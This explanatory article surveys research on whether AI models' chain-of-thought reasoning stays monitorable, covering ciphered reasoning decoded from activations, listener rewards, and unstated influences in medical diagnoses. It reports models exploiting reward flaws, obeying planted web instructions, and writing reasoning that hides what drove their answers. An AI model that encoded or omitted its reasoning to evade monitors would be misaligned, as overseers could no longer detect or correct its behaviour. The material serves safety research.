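Text that people struggle to follow may still be easy for another model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, stayed accurate on Zhu and colleagues' compressed passages, while university students did worse on them than on the originals. Since many monitors are models, such text may still be readable enough for oversight, depending on which models can read it and what the overseer needs to find in it.

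### What readable reasoning offers

Korbak and colleagues expect a model's reasoning to appear in its text partly because a transformer can't do long reasoning without writing it down. On easier tasks, they say, a model may write its reasoning down out of habit. That habit is a much weaker protection because later training could remove it. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms would probably require long planning, and therefore written reasoning, but they leave the question open.

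Monitors have caught models exploiting flaws in their rewards or obeying instructions planted on a website because the models' reasoning included explicit phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading the reasoning has also exposed faulty tests, including some in which the model had memorized the answers.

Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could end overseers' ability to monitor a model's reasoning. The first is drift, as reinforcement learning grows and human writing has less influence on the model. The second is training that acts directly on the reasoning, for example to make it shorter. The third is training the model to give pleasing answers, which can also affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both. The fourth is new architectures that might reason without words. The researchers suggest that developers consider going back to an earlier version if a model becomes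 harder to monitor during training. They don't recommend showing the reasoning to users, because that could create pressure to make it look respectable.

### Roger's forecast

In 2025, Roger gave a 70 percent chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would be able to understand the topics in at least 99 percent of chains of thought from ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. He excluded models deliberately trained or prompted to be harder to understand.

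The closest thing to a test for 2025 is *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the reasoning of five models on difficult problems they had solved, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow. Average scores ranged from 97.3 percent of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No chain of thought scored below 2, the rating for text in which some parts make sense and others don't. Recognizing the topic is easier than following the argument, so nearly all of these chains would probably have passed Roger's test.

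DeepSeek's R1 scored 99.2 percent in Google DeepMind's study, although it had one of the worst legibility ratings in Jose's study. The two studies used different scales and graders, and Google DeepMind left out wrong answers, where confused reasoning is more likely.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", though harder to monitor than that of past models. OpenAI, by contrast, published excerpts from its agents' reasoning alongside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would struggle with the originals.

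The strangest published example is the card puzzle in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5. Even there, an older model would probably recognize from the card symbols that the text was about a card game. The forecast has therefore probably held, especially if it applies to all chains of thought taken together, since such episodes seem rare. But none of this evidence comes from the three models Roger named.

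Understanding a text's topic is also not enough for a monitor, which could understand every word and still miss the text's purpose. A reader pointed out that notes on how a training method can fail look much the same whether the writer wants to avoid the failures or cause them. When the reader asked whether the forecast meant that the older models would be effective monitors, Roger said he had chosen something simpler to measure that he considered a decent proxy.

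### What weaker models can do with the text

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses a more demanding test, in which a weaker model has to continue a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers take a chain of thought that led to a correct answer, cut it at many points, and give the weaker model everything before the cut. The weaker model then tries to finish the problem. Its average accuracy across the cuts is the chain's transfer utility:

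TU = (1/N) · Σ A(x)

Here A(x) is the weaker model's accuracy after reading the first x percent of the text, and N is the number of cutting points. If its accuracy is 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent after successive quarters of the text, the transfer utility is 60 percent. If the text skips steps, so that accuracy stays at 30 percent through the third quarter and jumps to 90 after the fourth, the transfer utility is only 45 percent.

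A chain of thought that began with the answer would score very well on this measure, so the researchers also measured how evenly the weaker model's first successes were spread along the text.

They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. The readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and the smallest Llama 3.2, with one billion. The table gives results for seven of the 12 models, where 1 is the best rank.

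| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank | Evenness rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| QwQ 32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |

The study concludes that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weaker ones. GPT-OSS 120B fits this description, since it was the most accurate model and ranked next to last for transfer utility. But Kimi K2 and R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third on that measure. The study reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks, which could easily be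 chance.

Length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68. Longer reasoning may give a weak reader smaller steps to follow, and OpenAI has found longer chains of thought easier to monitor. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length.

These ranks differ sharply from legibility ratings. R1 and QwQ were among the least legible models in Jose's study, yet their reasoning was useful to weaker models. A judge may mark a text down for nonsense phrases that a reader can skip. GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning scored 99.7 percent for legibility in Google DeepMind's study but helped weaker models little.

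The researchers also asked weak models to check whether a chain of thought was correct. In mathematics, the monitors' warnings were more often right when the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. The rank correlation was 0.90 when a larger model had planted the errors. For science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. A small model can redo a calculation but can't check a fact it never learned, so it can fail as a monitor even when the text is plain and has not drifted.

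If the language itself makes a chain of thought unreadable, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate it. Roger expects a little fine-tuning could turn a strong pretrained model into a translator for any code that already exists on the internet. He thinks a code used by only one heavily trained model could be much harder to translate. Even a second copy trained on the same problems may not help if separate runs develop different codes. One of Roger's critics added that a translator can convey the gist and still lose an important detail.

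### Decoding a cipher from internal states

An overseer with access to the model's weights doesn't have to rely on the text. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried to recover a model's reasoning from its activations, the numbers the network calculates at each layer as it writes.

They started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from R1's output. They collected its English reasoning on tens of thousands of requests, converted it to ROT-13, and fine-tuned the model on the result. ROT-13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". The model still wrote its final answers in English.

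The test had 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. It gave the right capital 72 percent of the time. Allowing for misspellings, its encoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5 percent of cases and the right state in 83.7 percent. The model could therefore reason in the cipher, but these figures don't measure how well anyone could decode it.

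Fang and Marks used a technique called the logit lens to decode the reasoning. A language model normally converts the output of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of an earlier layer. Around layer 58 of 80, the most probable token was often the English word the model was partway through spelling in ROT-13.

Fang and Marks collected these tokens, removed repeats and kept only those with high probability. A small Llama model then rewrote the fragments as a paragraph, and a larger one scored how well the paragraph matched the true reasoning, from 0 to 10. Dropping the low-probability tokens clearly improved the results, and Fang and Marks describe the final accuracy as substantial.

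In one example, the model had to work out where the US president in 1905 was born. The fragments include "Roosevelt was president", "born New York City" and "capital York Albany correct?", which are enough to reconstruct the argument. But they also include "McKin", apparently from William McKinley, whom the reasoning never mentions. The model had written "William Howard Taft", and the shared first name seems to have led it to McKinley. A decoded transcript can therefore contain ideas that the model considered but didn't write.

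This was an easy case because the model learned the cipher from translations of its own English reasoning, and fine-tuning changed the model only slightly. It could keep reasoning much as before and convert the words to ROT-13 in its last layers. Fang and Marks expect a code that arises in reinforcement learning to be more complex and harder to map onto English.

The logit lens can show only tokens in the model's vocabulary. If a symbol came to mean "this plan fails because every free cell is full", no single token would express it. The symbol's meaning might also change between passages, and then no codebook could translate it. Fang and Marks could check their reconstruction of ROT-13 text against the original. With an unknown code, a paraphrasing model could turn misleading fragments into a fluent paragraph, and nobody would have the original to compare it with.

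Fang and Marks also tested a way to detect specific topics. They recorded the model's activations as it read a name such as "Sally Ride" in English, then looked for similar activations during the encoded reasoning. The similarity rose where the encoded text discussed that person. This could help an overseer who already knows which topic to look for.

### Rewarding text that others can follow

Developers could instead try to keep the text readable during training, as DeepSeek did with its language reward. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a method that rewards a model when other models can continue its reasoning and reach the same answer.

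A speaker model writes its reasoning and an answer. A program cuts the reasoning after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines and gives each piece to three listener models, which finish the problem themselves. The speaker receives one point for every listener answer that matches its own:

r = Σᵢ Σⱼ [aᵢⱼ = a]

Here a is the speaker's answer, aᵢⱼ is listener i's answer from piece j, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The maximum is nine points, and a match counts even if both answers are wrong. The listeners don't learn during this training, so they can't develop a private code with the speaker.

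Training with this reward alone made the speaker less accurate, so Sivakumaran and colleagues added a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, which scored only the answer and not the reasoning before it.

The table gives averages over four reasoning tests for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Another model rated legibility on Google DeepMind's scale. For the last column, the researchers added a hint to the question, such as a user's opinion about the answer. When the model changed its answer, they checked whether its text credited the hint.

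| Training | Accuracy | Legibility | Credits the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 93.2% | 65.9% |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 94.7% | 69.9% |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 91.1% | 63.6% |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 94.1% | 68.4% |

REMUL kept more than half of the accuracy gain from the correctness reward, and it improved legibility, which the correctness reward reduced. That reduction fits Sullivan and Koller's finding that RLVR can make reasoning harder to follow. But the differences are small, and the model's reasoning was very readable to begin with. The experiment doesn't show whether the listener reward could limit drift in a much longer training run, or repair reasoning that had already become strange.

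Most of the improvement in crediting hints disappeared when the researchers used three copies of Qwen3 as listeners instead of models from three developers. This may be because copies of the speaker can follow habits that are peculiar to it.

### Clear text that misleads

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The listener reward doesn't measure this directly. Suppose a model chooses an answer because the user suggested it, then writes a convincing argument that never mentions the user. If the argument persuades all the listeners, the model gets all nine points. It could also get them by putting its answer in the first line.

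Sivakumaran and colleagues found no sign that their model took the second shortcut. They tested this by forcing it to answer partway through its reasoning, and found that its answers depended on the remaining text slightly more than before training. The model also became more sensitive to mistakes they inserted into its reasoning. Together with the higher rate of crediting hints, these results suggest a small improvement in faithfulness.

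Another of their experiments shows that such a reward can increase a visible sign of faithfulness without making the reasoning more faithful in general. Training a model specifically to mention hints raised the rate at which it did so from 66 to 78 percent. However, accuracy fell by about 5 points, and the model depended less on its own reasoning in both of the other tests.

For this reason, a high legibility score means less after a developer has trained for it. Korbak and colleagues warn that directly training the reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model decides, though they think such training might also make models safer. Developers could limit the risk by judging the result with tests not used in training, as Sivakumaran and colleagues did.

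### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Even text that nobody has trained can leave out what mattered. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested models on difficult medical diagnoses in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought, so the text couldn't simply be a justification for an answer the model already had.

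They measured the influence of a detail, such as the patient's sex, by removing it from the case. If the model gives the right diagnosis with probability p₁ when the detail is present and p₀ when it is absent, the detail influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if removing the patient's sex lowers accuracy from 50 to 40 percent, the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24 percent. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

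Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need to write out the steps for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, and then take account of the patient's sex without writing that down. They expect text to be a reliable guide only when what an overseer is looking for itself requires many sequential steps. No translator or weaker reader can recover a factor that the text leaves out.

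How much a model can do without writing therefore limits what overseers can learn from any text it writes. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors studied this ability in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a project led by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

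The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for complex long-term plans to gain power.

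Part of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long the tasks take humans, many of which are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The results may also be too low, because reasoning models don't normally answer immediately. An earlier study found that the length of software tasks models can do with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. At these rates, three years would multiply task length by about 8 without written reasoning and by about 65 with it. The two trends come from different tasks, but they suggest that models will still need written reasoning for the longest tasks. This is less reassuring if a dangerous decision takes only a fixed amount of thought.

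GPT-6 Astra may already be ahead of the trend. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks the model can complete without any chain of thought (CoT) "is greatly expanded". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

Media reports say that Astra is a looped transformer, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. A looped transformer can pass information through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so information could return from a late layer to an early one without going through the text. For such a model, Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning must appear in writing would apply only to reasoning too long for the loops.
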